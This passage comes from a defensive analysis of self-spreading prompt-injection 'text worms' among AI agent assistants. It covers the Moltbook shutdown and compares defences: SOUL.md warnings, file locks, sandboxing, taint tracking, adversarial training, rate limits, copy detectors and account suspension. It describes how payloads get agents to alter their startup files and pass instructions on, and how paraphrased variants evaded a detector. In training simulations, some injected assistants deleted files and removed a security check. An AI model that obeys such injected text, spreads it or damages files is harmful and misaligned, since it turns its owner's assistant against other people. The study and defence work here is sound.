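Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The paper gives it as 44 hours, but the times it lists, from the evening of 31 January to the afternoon of 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. In one place it gives the start as 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. It also records 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is correct. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

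The agents survived the site's outage because their programs and files were on their owners' machines, and many were posting again within hours of the restart. They also went back to reading strangers' posts. After the restart, 87.7% of new connections began with one agent commenting on another's recent, little-noticed post, compared with 85.9% over the whole period. A payload in one of those agents' startup files would have had much the same access to new readers as before.

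Activity then continued for months. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments by 29 March, although Li's first version refers to the platform's closure as if it were permanent. If an administrator shuts a popular channel, it or a replacement will probably be busy again soon.

Nobody measured infection during the shutdown. Tran cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections on Moltbook in its first 72 hours, most of them from one source, but no one seems to have checked how many agents had stored them before or after the shutdown. The content of posts is a poor substitute for that count. Li found that anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, but this may not show that closure can end a craze. The first version of the paper, whose data stop on 5 February, put the post-shutdown figure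 at 0.14%, so some of the decline came after the site had reopened. Thousands of new agents were also joining at the time, which would dilute any older topic.

The model gives a rough idea of how a shutdown of this length could affect a worm. If one cycle lasted four hours and owners cleaned 5% of infected assistants in each, 57% of infections would remain after 44 hours and 42% after 68. These figures are this report's own calculations, and the cleaning rate is generous because it would require more than a quarter of owners with an infected assistant to find and fix the problem every day, while the site that might have alerted them was offline.

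Unlike the closure itself, the token reset meant that no agent could return until someone entered a new token for it. This kept out abandoned agents and gave every other owner a reason to look at their assistant. But entering the token was all an owner had to do, so an assistant with a payload in AGENTS.md could reconnect as easily as a clean one.

### Cutting off the warning

A channel that spreads a worm may also be the best way to tell people about it. In 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released the Morris worm, then realised that it was spreading far faster than he had intended. According to the appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but it got through too late to help because the worm had clogged the network.

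In that case the worm's traffic blocked the warning, but deliberately closing the channel can block one too. The administrator of the street chat may have no other way of reaching most of the forty neighbours. If he switches the chat off without explanation, they will probably assume that something is wrong with the app, and their assistants will go on loading the payload every morning. He would do better to collect phone numbers or e-mail addresses before an outbreak. A last message in the chat is a weaker substitute, because some owners see only what their assistants report, and those assistants may be infected.

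## Protecting the assistant: warnings, write limits and isolation

An owner can protect only one assistant, whereas an administrator can protect forty at once by closing the chat. Anna can warn her assistant about text worms, stop it from editing its own startup files, run it in isolation or choose a model that resists injections better. These measures mostly work by lowering *p*, the chance that contact with an infected assistant infects hers. If enough of her neighbours do the same, the worm may die out while the chat stays open.

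### A warning in SOUL.md

The easiest defence to add is a paragraph of text. Papadopoulos and colleagues put one at the end of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, warning the assistant that some agents carry "mind viruses", meaning goals or patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. The paragraph instructs the assistant to refuse if anyone asks it to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. The researchers generated the paragraph in one attempt and didn't tune it.

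The four action payloads stopped spreading once the warning was in place. Many of the warned assistants also cured the assistant trying to infect them, by persuading it to rewrite its SOUL.md. One cured assistant added a note to that file explaining how the payload had got in and advising itself not to follow the file's instructions blindly.

The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by running their rewriting process for 15 generations against warned assistants running Claude Haiku 4.5, testing more than 150 payloads. The model that rewrote the payloads could read the full conversations, which showed what it had to get around. No payload got past the first hop, and most didn't convince even the first target. Occasionally a target carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on. Only one rewritten version of the cryptocurrency advertisement spread at all. It made its request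 more subtly and infected about 5% of its first targets.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning works because a text worm must contain an instruction to pass it on, and the warning describes exactly that instruction. A payload without the instruction escapes the warning but can no longer spread as a worm.

They don't claim this will always hold. A payload built on a jailbreak might get the model to ignore its system prompt, including the warning, and their rewriting process didn't use known jailbreaks. They also can't rule out a payload that gets an assistant to spread it without mentioning spreading. They expect small changes to the warning would defeat such attempts. That may be true, but somebody would have to notice the new payload, write the change and get it into thousands of separate SOUL.md files.

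The researchers don't report how often a warned assistant refuses something harmless. "The street party has moved to Sunday, please tell the others" is a request to do something and pass it on. An assistant that took the warning literally would refuse it, and Anna might then delete the warning.

### Safety rules on OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from written rules. They took the rules from files that OpenClaw owners had published and tested three levels, each of which added to the one before:

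1. General caution, such as asking before acting externally and treating links as potentially hostile.
2. A rule that web pages, e-mails and other people's messages are data and never instructions.
3. A rule against changing its own workspace files because a chat message, a web page or a skill's set-up instructions say so.

They ran 180 trials at each level, 60 for each route, on all their models except Nemotron-3-Super. These are the worm's success rates:

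| Route | No added rules | General caution | Data rule added | File rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct text | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The rise from 65% to 75% for skills could easily be chance with 60 trials in each group, although the paper offers an explanation for it. The drop to 37% is too large to attribute to chance, but it still wouldn't do much against an outbreak. By my calculation, in the SIS model with five contacts per cycle and a cleaning rate of 5%, lowering *p* from 65% to 37% reduces the equilibrium share of infected assistants only from 96% to 95%.

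A one-paragraph warning stopped the payloads in "Mind Viruses", while the best rules Zhang and colleagues found only roughly halved AgentWorm's success. Differences between the models probably explain much of this gap. The attempt to defeat the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already rejected every harmful ideology without a warning, and AgentWorm's models were more compliant from the start.

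The wording of the rules may also matter. None of the OpenClaw rules mentions text that spreads itself. The strictest one forbids certain file edits, but assistants sometimes have good reasons to edit their files, so a payload's edits can look like ordinary setup work. A rule against copying a block of instructions to everyone in a chat might be harder to evade, because that behavior has fewer innocent explanations.

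AgentWorm could also use links and skills, and it had three attempts at each target. These advantages can't be the whole explanation, because direct text still succeeded in 35% of trials under the strictest rule.

The paper's explanation is that the model follows whichever is more specific, the rule or the payload. This applies only once both are in the file, and the assistant had to break the rule to put the payload there. The strictest rule explicitly mentions skill set-up instructions, yet the skill route still succeeded half the time.

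Neither team reports having given AgentWorm's models the warning from "Mind Viruses", which would be the obvious next experiment. An owner loses little by adding both texts, but shouldn't rely on them with a model as compliant as Minimax-M2.5.

### Locking the startup files

A warning works only if the model follows it. Blocking writes to AGENTS.md in the program itself breaks the storage step, because the payload can't get into the file however convincing the message was.

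OpenClaw can limit which files an assistant may access, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that setting. The closest evidence comes from *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which switched off file writing on Framework A, one of its three unnamed programs. The payload could no longer persist, but the assistant could still pass it on, presumably during the conversation in which it arrived. Blocking file writes would therefore shorten an infection but not prevent it.

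Locking only the startup files leaves the assistant's ordinary files writable. In the "Mind Viruses" chains, payloads in ordinary files spread about a third as often as those in SOUL.md. A lock might reduce spread by a similar amount, though a worm written for locked assistants would presumably spread better through ordinary files than those payloads did.

The lock makes the assistant less convenient to use. If Anna tells her assistant always to answer in Norwegian, it can't save that in its standing instructions, so she has to edit the file herself. MEMORY.md is the hardest case because it is a startup file that the assistant is supposed to write to. Locking it defeats its purpose, but leaving it open means the payload can be saved in a file that loads automatically.

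An assistant that can run commands under Anna's account could remove the write protection from a file. That protection should therefore be controlled by a different account, or by a part of the program that the assistant can't change.

### Asking the owner first

The program can hold each change to a startup file until the owner accepts it, rather than refusing every change. The assistant can then still learn Anna's preferences, but a payload can alter the file only if it gets the model to attempt the change and Anna to accept it.

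Neither AgentWorm nor "Mind Viruses" tested approval against a text worm, but there is some evidence of its drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub reports about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving requests, then loosened the settings. Another clicked "Always Allow" for a harmless command that prints the user's name, and this allowed the whole command shell, which can run anything. In a third report, a security setting had no effect in one version of the program.

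Fourteen complaints can't show how common such problems are, and they concern commands, which an assistant may run all day. Startup files presumably change much less often. Answering questions about only those files might take Anna a minute a week, and she'd be more likely to read a question she rarely sees.

The owner may still give the wrong answer when asked to approve a change. The AgentWorm payload looked like a routine configuration update, and an owner in a hurry could accept it for the same reason the model did. She could judge the change more easily if the question included the exact lines to be added and where the request came from. For example, "Someone in the street chat wants this added to your assistant's instructions" would alarm her more than "Update AGENTS.md?"

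### Sandboxing

OpenClaw's sandbox setting runs the assistant's tools inside a Docker container, which has its own files. The assistant can edit the container's copy of AGENTS.md, but OpenClaw discards the edit when the session ends and loads the original file in the next one.

The sandbox was the only built-in control Zhang and colleagues tested that broke the infection cycle. Across four models, all three routes and all three payload types, no assistant stored the payload, ran it after a restart or passed it on in a new channel. The researchers ran only five trials for each combination of model, route and payload, but more would have added little because the program discards the edit whatever the model decides. The sandbox should fail only if it is itself faulty, whereas a written rule might fail even after holding in 180 trials.

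Such faults do occur, and the researchers didn't look for ways out of the container. They tested for spreading with a fresh prompt in a fresh channel, so they probably wouldn't have counted copies that the assistant posted before its session ended. A session that lasts for days could produce many such copies. The sandbox also covers only what the tools write, so the payload could return if the program itself saves incoming messages in a database and searches them later.

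A sandbox that discards the payload also discards the shopping list, the notes on Anna's preferences and the report she asked for yesterday. Nobody measured this drawback. Anna could keep one folder, but if the assistant reads it in later sessions, a payload can survive there too. The setting suits an assistant that answers questions in a chat better than one that manages a long project.

### What owners switch on

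Zhang and colleagues also checked whether owners use these controls. On 27 April 2026 they collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index. They found 104 files from 88 projects and kept 82 after removing duplicates and files their software couldn't read. They looked for limits on commands, the sandbox, and gateway authentication, which controls who can connect to the assistant directly.

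| Type of file | Number | Limits on commands | Sandbox | Gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Nobody had switched on the sandbox. Since 81% of the backups had authentication, simple carelessness doesn't explain this. Authentication keeps strangers from connecting to Anna's assistant, but it doesn't stop a text worm, which arrives in a chat she has asked the assistant to read.

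Only 50 of the files came from installations that somebody had run, out of more than 40,000. Even if those 50 were a random sample, finding no sandbox among them would be compatible with about 7% of owners using one. They aren't random, since people who publish their configuration may be more careless or more expert than average. The survey would also miss an owner who runs all of OpenClaw in a virtual machine. That protects the rest of the computer, but the assistant can still edit AGENTS.md, which is inside the virtual machine with it.

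The researchers also scanned 393 ready-made SOUL.md files from the two largest community collections. About 55% had no security rules. The rest mostly had privacy rules, such as not recording passwords or keys. At most about 1% of the files included instructions for the assistant to protect its own configuration, though the paper gives the count as "fewer than 5" in one place and none in another.

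Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw should turn the sandbox on by default. The survey supports this, since most owners seem to keep the defaults. However, some would surely turn the sandbox off as soon as their assistant forgot something, so it would have to let the assistant remember ordinary things safely.

### The re-entry defence

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defence called RTW-A, which lets an assistant keep files between sessions but controls which of them can get back to the model. It does this by labelling text with its source.

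Labels of this kind already exist as role tags, but the model reads those as part of its input and can misjudge them. In RTW-A, the program keeps the labels and enforces them, so it doesn't matter whether the model understands or respects them. On Anna's computer, it would work like this:

1. **Seal the startup files.** The program records AGENTS.md and SOUL.md as clean and refuses all edits while the assistant is running. Only a trusted update from outside, such as one signed by an administrator, can change them.
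2. **Mark the session.** When the assistant reads a message from the street chat, the program marks the session as contaminated. It does this for every outside message, because it can't tell which ones are harmful.
3. **Limit what a marked session can do.** The assistant can still summarise, sort and analyse. If it tries to send a message, run a command or change a permission, the program refuses or asks for approval.
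4. **Label what it writes.** The assistant can save ordinary files, but the program labels them as tainted, and the label stays on the file after the session ends.
5. **Block the return.** If a later session tries to load a tainted file while it still has its full powers, the program refuses. Ordinary software may still check the file, as long as it doesn't show the model the text.
6. **Check new memories.** Notes for long-term memory go into a waiting area that the program doesn't load. It moves a note into trusted memory only if the note has a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, covers a permitted subject, carries little authority and expires after a set time. The model can propose notes but can't approve them.

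The rule in step 5 can be written as

Tainted(*f*) ∧ R(*f*) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny,

where *f* is a file, R(*f*) is a read that shows its text to the model, and HighCap means that the session can still take risky actions. For each file, the safe histories have the form R\*W\*: any number of such reads, followed by any number of writes of outside text. Once outside text has gone in, the model doesn't get to read the file again with its full powers.

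The paper proves that a worm can't complete its cycle under these rules. The proof has two cases. If the payload returns through a file, the program stops it at the read. If it comes straight from a message, the program stops the risky action that would store it where it loads automatically or send it to someone else.

The proof holds only if the program sees every read and every risky action, labels survive restarts and renaming, the starting files are clean, and the model cannot remove a label. An assistant that can run any command can copy a file without the program detecting it, and the paper acknowledges that such systems would need extra enforcement from the operating system or a container. The proof also assumes that the program denies a risky action, but step 3 lets the owner approve it, so the worm will still spread if Anna approves a reply that contains the payload.

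The researchers tested RTW-A on Framework A, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They say ordinary work continued undisturbed, but they don't report the number of trials, the false alarm rate or any measure of delay.

The missing false-alarm rate matters a great deal because step 2 treats every outside message as dangerous. Anna's assistant is meant to read the street chat and answer it. Under a strict reading of the rules, it would need her approval for every answer, since each one follows an outside message. The paper reports that assistants still sent messages "in response to authorized operations" but doesn't explain what that covers. If it includes ordinary replies to the same chat, the worm can again spread through them. Otherwise, the assistant can only draft replies for Anna to send, which many people might accept even though they installed it to reply on its own.

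### Training the model to refuse

The defenses so far don't change the model. A better-trained model could refuse to store the payload, act on it or pass it on, and the owner would only have to switch to it.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how GPT-Red started as a model with no hacking training and repeatedly competed against several other models in simulations of web browsing, e-mail, calendars and programming. GPT-Red got better at finding injections while the defenders got better at resisting them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the defenders earned rewards both for resisting and for finishing their original task, so a model that refused everything would have scored badly. OpenAI reports that its models did not become more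 likely to refuse legitimate requests.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. Cross dates the discovery to 27 June. In one example, the user asks the assistant to answer an e-mail that contains hidden instructions. These make the assistant include the whole original message in its reply, which passes the instructions on to the recipient. Other examples used files, code comments and the workplace chat service Slack. Some also did damage, with one assistant deleting a folder of reports and another removing a security check from a program's build script.

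All of this happened with simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. In each published example, one assistant reproduces the payload but no second assistant picks it up, so OpenAI has shown less of the cycle than AgentWorm did. The e-mail and file examples used experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack example used GPT-5.5. Cross gives no success rates.

OpenAI is responding by making self-copying one of GPT-Red's explicit goals, so that future models encounter such payloads during training. This is promising because the "Mind Viruses" experiments suggest that models can learn to object to self-copying in general. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had their warning in its system prompt.

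How much the training will help depends on how closely a real worm resembles the training attacks. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, while The Decoder gives a rate of roughly 3.8% for "stronger" ones. If *p* were equal to these rates, occasional cleaning would be enough to end an outbreak at 0.05% but not at 3.8%.

Training doesn't fully protect models even from attacks that OpenAI knows about. An early version of GPT-Red found a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and Help Net Security reports that the method now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Måløy's Word worm still worked on GPT-5.6 in July, though GPT-Red may not yet have been training models against self-copying.

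The training also benefits only the models of the company that does it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, and none of AgentWorm's five models came from OpenAI, so an owner who picks one of them because it's cheap or open gets no benefit from GPT-Red.

### Why blocking commands leaves carriers

Blocking dangerous commands protects the computer but does very little to stop a worm, because the assistant can still edit files and send messages. In the AgentWorm trials, limits on commands reduced the share of assistants that passed on the payload only from 76% to 70%. If we use those rates for *p*, the cleaning rate needed to end an outbreak with five contacts per cycle drops only from 79% to 78%, by our own calculation.

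Anna may be safe because her assistant can't run commands, but it can still infect Ben's assistant, which can run them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the same problem in organisations, where an assistant with few powers can carry a payload to one with many. It also calculates how two groups of assistants can together sustain a worm that neither could sustain alone.

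For a simple version of that calculation, suppose a company has some assistants that answer outside e-mail and others that manage its servers. Each infected assistant infects an average of 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the other group before someone cleans it. Within either group alone, the outbreak would die out, because 0.6 is below 1. Across both groups, each infected assistant infects 1.1 others, so the outbreak grows. In the paper's own example, which also uses invented numbers, the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the assistants from outside text and controlling what they store lowers it to 0.381. Blocking commands would barely change it, because the figure measures how many assistants are infected by each one, not what infected assistants can do.

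## Limiting spread from the channel and the model provider

Most OpenClaw owners seem to keep the default settings, so a defence that each owner must switch on will protect few assistants. A channel's administrator, a skill marketplace or the company that serves a model can act on many assistants at once. Each can slow the worm or block one of its routes while people keep using the chat.

### Rate limits

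The case for rate limits comes from older work on network worms. In *Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, Williamson observes that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy one mostly goes back to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting how often a computer can contact new machines should therefore slow a worm and hardly affect normal use. Williamson wanted the limit to work automatically because viruses spread far faster than people can respond.

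Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. Their program keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and lets connections to those through at once. Connections to other machines wait in a queue, which releases one destination per second. If the queue reaches 100 entries, a sign that something is wrong, the program blocks all further connection requests. Until then it only delays connections, so a false alarm usually makes the user wait about a second. In tests, it took less than a second to stop the Nimda worm from spreading from an infected machine.

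The throttle stops an infected computer from sending but does not remove the infection. Its effect on an outbreak depends on how many machines use the throttle. Twycross and Williamson found that worms spread substantially less when 75% of machines did.

The SIS model gives a similar result for assistants. Suppose a limit cuts each assistant's contacts from five per cycle to one every two cycles, and 40% of contacts with an infected assistant succeed. By this report's calculation, the cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak falls from 67% with no limits to 39% if three quarters of assistants are limited, and to 17% if all of them are. When only three quarters are limited, the remaining quarter causes about three quarters of new infections. A limit on the channel's server avoids this problem because it covers every account there.

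Williamson and Parry proposed such a limit for instant messaging. They analysed normal use of a server with 710 users and concluded that throttling would slow and stop malicious software there. SC Media gives sample settings that keep a list of five recent contacts and allow messages to about two other people a day.

This kind of limit would do little to stop a text worm in a group chat. The AgentWorm payload travels in an assistant's ordinary posts to a group it already belongs to, so the assistant contacts nobody new and needn't post more often. One post can also reach all forty households, so even if the administrator limited Anna's assistant to two posts a day, every other assistant in the chat could still read the payload twice a day.

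Rate limits work better on private messages and e-mail because the sender has to address each recipient. Williamson also designed a throttle for e-mail viruses, which send messages to many different addresses at a much higher rate than people do. Morris II wouldn't show that pattern because it waits for the user to write an e-mail and then goes to that e-mail's recipients.

Limiting repeated messages to the same recipient might help more, because in the AgentWorm trials extra attempts infected many of the assistants that had resisted the first one. A channel could make an assistant wait before it messages the same recipient again, although this would also slow ordinary conversations.

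Attackers can get around limits on individual accounts by opening more accounts. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz said he had his AI agent register a million users on Moltbook, according to Fortune (2026). An attacker with that many accounts could seed a worm widely, but the limits would still apply to ordinary owners' assistants that became infected. A limit meant only for assistants works only if the channel can recognise them. Nagli found that Moltbook couldn't tell an AI agent from a person running a script, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026).

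### Holding and deleting messages

A channel can hold a suspicious message until someone has checked it, but it must do this before delivery. In the AgentWorm trace, the second assistant edited its AGENTS.md within half a minute, so a moderator who deleted the message five minutes later would have been too late.

The prompt injections in the early Moltbook assessment that Tran cites averaged about seven an hour, which a few volunteers could review. But Moltbook gained nearly 17 million posts and comments in its first two months, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 1.5% of them would have added about 170 harmless messages an hour to review. Most of the injections came from one account, so the site could have stopped most of them by holding that account's posts.

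Deleting old messages protects assistants that haven't read them yet, such as one that joins the chat later and reads the history. It doesn't clean assistants that have already stored the payload.

Deletion can be more effective if the assistant uses the mailbox as its memory. Morris II persists because the assistant searches stored e-mails for background, so a company that runs both the mail service and the search index could remove the payload from both. It would have to find every copy, including those in sent replies and quoted threads.

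### Looking for copied text

A text worm has to copy itself into what the assistant writes. The Virtual Donkey, the detector that Cohen and colleagues built for Morris II, looks for this copying. It compares each draft with the e-mails the model received, using three standard measures of shared wording, and a small classifier uses the highest score on each measure to classify the draft. If the classifier flags a possible worm, the program warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft. The check is quick and takes little compute because it doesn't need a second call to a language model.

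Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 10,000 e-mails, half of them infected. It caught every copy of the worm, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. But infected drafts would be much rarer in ordinary use. If one draft in 10,000 carried a worm, users would see about 150 false warnings for each real one, and many would learn to ignore the warnings. Real warnings would be more common during an outbreak.

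The detector did nearly as well on worms with different harmful tasks and slightly worse on worms with different jailbreaks. Its performance dropped most when Hillary Clinton's e-mails replaced Enron's. On those e-mails, it scored an infected draft higher than a harmless one between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the version.

All these tests used worms that copy their own wording. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a public version of the detector on instructions that could change form. The instructions told an e-mail assistant to do a harmless sum with a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Xiao prepared 72 variants, including paraphrases, reordered versions and encoded text, and ran each through a chain of three assistants. The first assistant's output counted as still working if both later assistants did the sum correctly with new numbers.

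Xiao also collected legitimate replies, half of which quoted a message or reused a template because the user had asked for that. These are the results at the detector's standard setting:

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that still worked on the next two assistants | 19 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Working outputs the detector missed | 8 of 19 | None to detect |
| Ordinary acknowledgements flagged | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
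| Requested paraphrases flagged | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Requested quotations flagged | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Requested template replies flagged | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The detector missed 42% of the outputs that still worked and flagged most of the copying that users had asked for. Xiao also tested a stricter setting, chosen because it raised no false alarms on a first set of legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna. On the main test set, it still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 working outputs.

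This is a small study by one author, and all 72 variants carry the same procedure. With only 19 working outputs, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower than 42%. Few people's mail is half quotations and templates, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower in practice. But Xiao also found a reason for the detector's high accuracy in the original tests. In the public test data, items were labeled "infected" exactly when they contained a particular phrase from the payload, and none of the 19 working outputs contained that phrase. The original tests therefore showed that the detector could find copied wording, which is easier than finding instructions that still work.

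Paraphrasing also has a drawback for the attacker, because reworded payloads tend to lose their content over successive hops. A copy detector would most easily catch payloads that copy themselves exactly, so it might force attackers to use ones that are more likely to lose their harmful part along the way, although some of these could still spread.

The same text can also be legitimate in one situation and harmful in another. If Anna asks her assistant to forward a street party notice word for word, the forwarded message may look like a worm copying itself. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the source and the reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A detector given only the text must be wrong in half of these cases. A group chat administrator has even less information than that detector, because Anna's request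 never appears in the chat.

An administrator does have the advantage of being able to compare posts from many assistants. A long passage posted by six unrelated assistants is more suspicious than one assistant quoting one message. The administrator could also check whether many assistants recommend the same skill or web address, which would work even if they worded their recommendations differently. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Xiao tested this, and popular links spread in the same way. On a service with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the company running it can't read the posts, so a member of the chat would have to run the check.

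### Who can message whom

A company's administrator can also decide which assistants may message each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two layouts in their six-assistant programming team. In the first, the infected assistant could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which could then reach the other four.

Far fewer assistants became infected in the second layout. The payload usually failed at the second hop, when the go-between had to pass it on, though in some trials the go-between infected the others. This fits the results when all the assistants were connected, where the first infected assistant did much of the spreading itself and could keep messaging the others to reinforce the idea.

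The result probably overstates the protection, because the researchers tuned those payloads on the fully connected team. An attacker who expected a go-between could tune a payload to survive the extra hop. In the AgentWorm relays, almost every hop succeeded when the worm spread through a skill, so one extra hop would hardly have slowed it.

A go-between is more useful if it is hard to infect. Suppose each message has a 40% chance of infecting its recipient. An assistant connected to five colleagues infects two of them on average. With a go-between, the average is about one, counting the go-between and any assistants it infects. If a resistant model and a warning cut the go-between's risk to 5%, the average falls to 0.13. The company has to protect only one assistant well, but that assistant can reach all the others if the protection fails.

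Neighbours have less control over the layout. They could split the street chat into four groups of ten, so that a post reached at most nine other households. However, an assistant that belonged to two groups could carry the payload between them, and its owner might join all four.

### Withdrawing a skill or web page

ClawHub or a hosting company can take down a skill or web page, which breaks every chain of infection that depends on it, including chains in private chats that no outsider can see. A takedown doesn't remove installed copies of the skill or undo changes to AGENTS.md. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a takedown during an outbreak. The attacker could publish the same payload under a new name, but assistants that were already infected would keep recommending the removed one unless they also fetched new instructions from another address the attacker controlled.

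The timing of a withdrawal matters because a skill can seem harmless for a long time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an imaginary company whose assistants share a skill that contains a hidden rule. The assistants behave normally for months, until an e-mail triggers the rule. By then, withdrawing the skill would protect only future users.

A marketplace could do more for existing users if the agent program regularly checked installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones and disabled any matches. Disabling a skill would not undo any changes it had already made to AGENTS.md, so the marketplace could also use its download records, if it keeps them, to tell owners to check their files.

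A hosting company could likewise replace the attacker's page with a blank one and record which computers still request it. Most of those requests would come from infected assistants, so the record would help to find them even after the chat had closed. The assistants would probably also follow instructions on the page for removing the worm, but by posting them the company would be running its own prompt injection on strangers' computers without knowing what else it might break.

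### Suspending accounts at the model provider

Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle find their customers' infected assistants and suspend the accounts. They can see more than the channel's operator can, because a payload in Anna's AGENTS.md reaches the provider in every session, even if the chat is closed and the assistant is only a carrier. Suspending the account would also stop the assistant from spreading the payload through any channel, as long as the assistant depends on that provider.

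False alarms are a more serious problem here than in an e-mail program, where a user can dismiss a mistaken warning. A suspended assistant stops answering customers or managing a calendar. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1.5% of drafts, a healthy assistant that writes 50 a day has about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm each day, assuming the errors are independent. A provider that suspended accounts after one alert would soon cut off most customers whose assistants are healthy.

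The provider could instead look for the same unusual passage in many customers' startup files. A match alone wouldn't be enough to identify a worm, because thousands of owners use OpenClaw's default SOUL.md or copy one from a public collection. The evidence would be better if the passage told the assistant to give the text to other assistants, particularly if it had recently appeared in the files of otherwise unconnected customers. Someone would still need to check that it wasn't, for example, a company's instruction to share a safety notice.

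The provider should act against an account only when a known payload appears in the assistant's own instructions or output. If it suspended every account that received the payload, anyone could disable Anna's assistant by posting it in the street chat. Xiao notes a similar danger with defensive refusals, which an attacker can trigger on purpose to stop an assistant from working.

Searching for payloads also means scanning private material. Each request may contain Anna's profile, her e-mails and messages from neighbours who never agreed to send anything to OpenAI or Anthropic. Automatic matching against a known payload is less intrusive than employees reading the conversations, but it only works after someone has identified the payload. A broader search for suspicious text would find new worms sooner but expose more harmless messages to human review. Once a company has built such a search,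 it or a government could use it to look for other things.

A provider could start with measures milder than suspension, such as telling the owner which lines look infected or refusing only the requests that would post the payload. It could also add the "Mind Viruses" warning to the instructions of every assistant it serves, so that nobody would have to add it to thousands of separate SOUL.md files.

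None of these measures removes the payload from the owner's computer. If OpenAI suspended Anna's account, she might not know why, and she could connect the assistant to another company's model in a few minutes. OpenClaw would then load the same AGENTS.md. Providers could share descriptions of known payloads to prevent this, but they would need to agree on what counts as infected. A provider may also be unable to identify the owner when requests come through an intermediary such as OpenRouter.

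Coverage would have to be very high if owners rarely clean their assistants. Suppose the participating providers suspended every infected assistant before it could infect another. In the SIS model, this would have the same effect as making their customers' assistants immune. With Kimi-K2.5's success rate, the providers would have to serve about 95% of all assistants if owners of the rest cleaned 5% of infections per cycle, or about 37% if those owners cleaned half.

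OpenAI and Anthropic together probably can't reach as many as 95% of OpenClaw assistants, because several of the models that owners use most come from other companies. Some of these, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them without a provider. These two need powerful hardware, but smaller open models run on much cheaper machines. An assistant that uses a local model has no provider account to suspend, and no outside company sees its startup files.

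Even the person who owns the hardware may not have chosen to run the model. Guan and colleagues built a worm, though not a text worm, that installed its own model service on machines with suitable graphics processors and started a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

A text worm can spread among open models that are less capable than the best commercial ones, because it only needs a model that can edit a file and repeat a message. All five models in the AgentWorm trials could do that. If the most resistant models are available only from a few companies, the assistants those companies can't control may also be the easiest to infect.

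## Cleaning infected assistants and reconnecting them

A provider can suspend Anna's account and an administrator can close the chat, but somebody still has to remove the payload from her computer. The order of cleanup matters because a payload left in one place can reinfect the others.

The standard reference for this kind of work is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of SP 800-61, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. It distinguishes containment (stopping an incident from growing), eradication (removing whatever keeps it going) and recovery (restoring systems and confirming that they work). NIST wrote it for organisations with ordinary computer systems, and it doesn't cover startup files.

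Official guidance for agents is more general. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, organisations are advised to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't give them specific steps to follow.

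The procedure in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* is to stop the program, restrict who can message it, change its credentials and read the logs. It has no step for restoring startup files or clearing memory, so an owner who followed it exactly could restart the assistant with the payload still in AGENTS.md. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* covers much of what is missing by giving an order of recovery steps for agents. The steps below draw on all of these sources, but applying them to a text worm on one person's computer is this report's own work.

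### The steps in order

1. **Stop it sending.** Anna shuts down OpenClaw, along with any app that would restart it, and cancels the assistant's access to her accounts. Until she does, it can infect someone else at any moment. NIST notes that responders sometimes let an attacker continue so that they can watch him, and warns that this delay can be dangerous.
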